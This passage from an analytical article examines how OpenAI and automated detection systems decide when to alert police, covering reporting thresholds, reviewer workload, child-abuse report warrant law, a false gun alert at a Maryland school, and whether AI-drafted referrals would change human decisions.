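At least one referral seems to have worked as intended. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail that he meant to abduct, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which passed the case to investigators in Palm Beach, Florida. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and banned him from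 contacting her or owning a gun. The case would probably have met the old threshold too, because it involved an identifiable victim and a stated intention.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about harder cases. At a meeting in summer 2025, employees from several departments discussed about ten cases to decide the criteria for telling the police. Mint reports that investigators wanted to tell the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company has also said that an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family.

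One of the cases concerned a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. The lack of known violence is weak evidence that the decision was right, because if users like him had a 2% chance of attacking, 98% of decisions not to report them would look correct afterwards.

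OpenAI's October post also announced measures that do not need a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats. It is working on notifying parents when it pauses a teenager's account. Parents could be better able than the police to judge whether a violent story is only fiction, but they have to receive the notification in time. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* mentions a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

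### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI's April post outlines how a referral happens. Software looks for signs of harm in what users write and do. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged activity in context and can dismiss it, act on a breach of the rules, or escalate it. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and sometimes advice from mental health experts. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the inquiry that experts in the legal team make the judgment calls.

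The outline omits most of the information needed to judge the system as a set of alerts, including how many flags a reviewer sees in a day, how long each takes to review and what share are correct. A reviewer with ten flags a day could read months of a user's conversations, while one with 500 would have about a minute for each flag.

It is also unclear whether the flag on Van Rootselaar's account showed a single message, a summary, a risk score or the whole conversation. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* gives the closest public description. It cites Mother Jones as reporting that OpenAI banned the account because she had discussed an attack on a famous, real shopping mall. A real target makes the decision not to alert the police harder to defend, but a distant and famous one may have looked more like fantasy than her own school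 would have.

### Reports that nobody has opened

American companies cannot set such a threshold for child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report apparent cases when they become aware of them, however unlikely further harm may seem. The reports go to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI explains in its child safety data for early 2025 that the center reviews the reports and sends them to the police, and that the reports can identify the user and the victim and include the material itself.

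Much of the detection is automatic. A service can calculate a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. If it matches one, the software can send a report without any employee opening the file.

In the United States, police may need a warrant to open a file that a company has reported but only its software has checked. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search by the government, but not for one by a private company. If a company employee has already looked at the file, the police can usually look at it too, because they learn nothing the private search had not revealed. But if only software has checked it, an officer who opens it may be the first person to see what is in it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court in California ruled that an investigator had needed a warrant to open four images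 reported by Google, because no Google employee had opened them. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have allowed police to open matched files without a warrant, so the rule depends partly on where the case is.

In an invented example, a police unit receives 2,000 reports a month. Half contain a file that no one at the company that sent it has opened, and police need a warrant for each of those, which takes two hours to get. The warrants would take 2,000 hours a month, more than ten full-time investigators can work. Company employees could open the same files in about 17 hours, at a minute each, though the work is distressing.

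Software could draft the warrant applications from the reports for an officer and a judge to review. That might cut the time per application from two hours to 20 minutes. But it would also give judges a thousand nearly identical documents a month to sign, which would likely cause approval fatigue.

Volume also makes urgent cases harder to find. In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the number of reports overwhelmed police, who often could not tell from a report which children were in immediate danger. There are also more reports than cases. OpenAI notes that it may send several reports about the same user or file. The current system favours reporting everything, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes adding AI to help prioritise the most harmful cases.

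### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A warning can also reach the police after somebody has correctly rejected it. On 20 October 2025, software that searches security-camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed officers handcuffed him and found no weapon.

The alert had gone to both the school district's safety staff and the school's administrators. The safety staff looked at it, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal, who had seen the alert but missed the cancellation, told the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. By then the message had passed through two people who had good reason to trust the person before them, and the officers who came to the school were responding to a colleague's request rather than to a doubtful image.

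The result was an error of commission, whereas OpenAI's failure to report Van Rootselaar was, at least in hindsight, one of omission. The safety staff judged correctly, but they shared the alert with people who could act on it before hearing the result.

The district could instead have waited for a reviewer to confirm the alert before sending it to the school. Suppose one alert in 200 shows a real gun and a review takes one minute. For every 200 alerts, waiting would delay the response to one gun by a minute and keep up to 199 false alarms from reaching the school. A minute matters a great deal during a shooting, so a district might prefer to send the alert immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and require the principal to check its current status before calling anyone.

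If the software had drafted a police call instead of an alert, and had sent the draft only to the safety staff for approval, their rejection would have ended the matter. But the protection would have come from putting one person in charge of the decision, which the district could also do for alerts.

### Whether a drafted referral would have changed the decision

In June 2025, OpenAI's software could in principle have given managers a complete draft referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), containing the most worrying messages, the user's details and the reasons for concern. The managers would have had to approve or reject it. No study has tested whether a draft like this changes what an AI company reports to the police.

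One argument for a draft is that it would have made the decision more concrete. The managers apparently discussed whether the case met a threshold. With a letter in front of them, they would also have had to consider whether they were willing to withhold it. Doctors let about nine in ten of the prepared palliative care orders stand, but those orders went ahead unless somebody cancelled them, and a police referral presumably would not go out by default.

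The company also needs to know where to send a draft. Castanet's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* reports that on 12 February, the day after police named the killer, OpenAI asked the office of British Columbia's premier how to contact the RCMP. If the company did not have a suitable contact then, it probably did not have one in June either. In O'Leary's letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which would help whether a person or software writes the referral.

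The draft could also have given the managers a smaller step to take. It might have told the police, without declaring an emergency, that OpenAI had banned a local user for describing gun violence and saw no sign of an immediate attack. The police could then have compared this with what they already knew about her. Managers unwilling to send officers to a teenager's door might have accepted such a note, although they could not have controlled what the police did with it.

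A draft might not have helped, because preparing the referral was never the difficult part. About a dozen people had discussed the account, which probably took more time than writing to the police would have. Some of them had already argued for a report, and the managers had rejected the idea. Drafts help most when people agree with an action but do not get round to it, and these managers seem to have disagreed with it.

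Software that followed OpenAI's rules might not have drafted a referral. Under the old threshold, it could have recommended banning the account and closing the case. The managers would then have been approving a recommendation to take no further action, as security analysts do when they accept a "harmless" verdict. Employees who wanted to call the police would have had to argue against that recommendation as well as against their managers.

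A well-written draft can also make weak evidence look stronger. If it quotes the six most violent messages from a long piece of fiction, the police may believe they are dealing with a planned attack. The reviewer is supposed to prevent this, but most of the physicians who checked drafted replies to patients missed the errors planted in them, even with the patient's message beside the draft. A reviewer at OpenAI would have to read through a long chat history to see what the draft had left out.

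In this case, a lower threshold would probably have mattered more than a draft, since OpenAI says its new criteria would have led to a referral. A draft might matter more in cases that never reach a meeting, where a single reviewer with a long queue has to choose between clicking "dismiss" and writing a report.

OpenAI could test this with old cases. It could give all reviewers the same files and criteria, and give a randomly chosen half of the reviewers drafted referrals as well. The files would need to include enough users whom police later found to be dangerous, because a random sample would contain almost none. Suppose reviewers with only the alert refer 50 of 100 dangerous users and nine of 900 harmless ones, while those with drafts refer 70 and 45. The drafts would have led to 20 more correct referrals and 36 more wrong ones. Harmless users are far more common in ordinary use, so the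 same change in behaviour would produce many more wrong referrals for each correct one. If one flagged user in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the earlier example, each additional correct referral would come with about 2,000 additional wrong ones.
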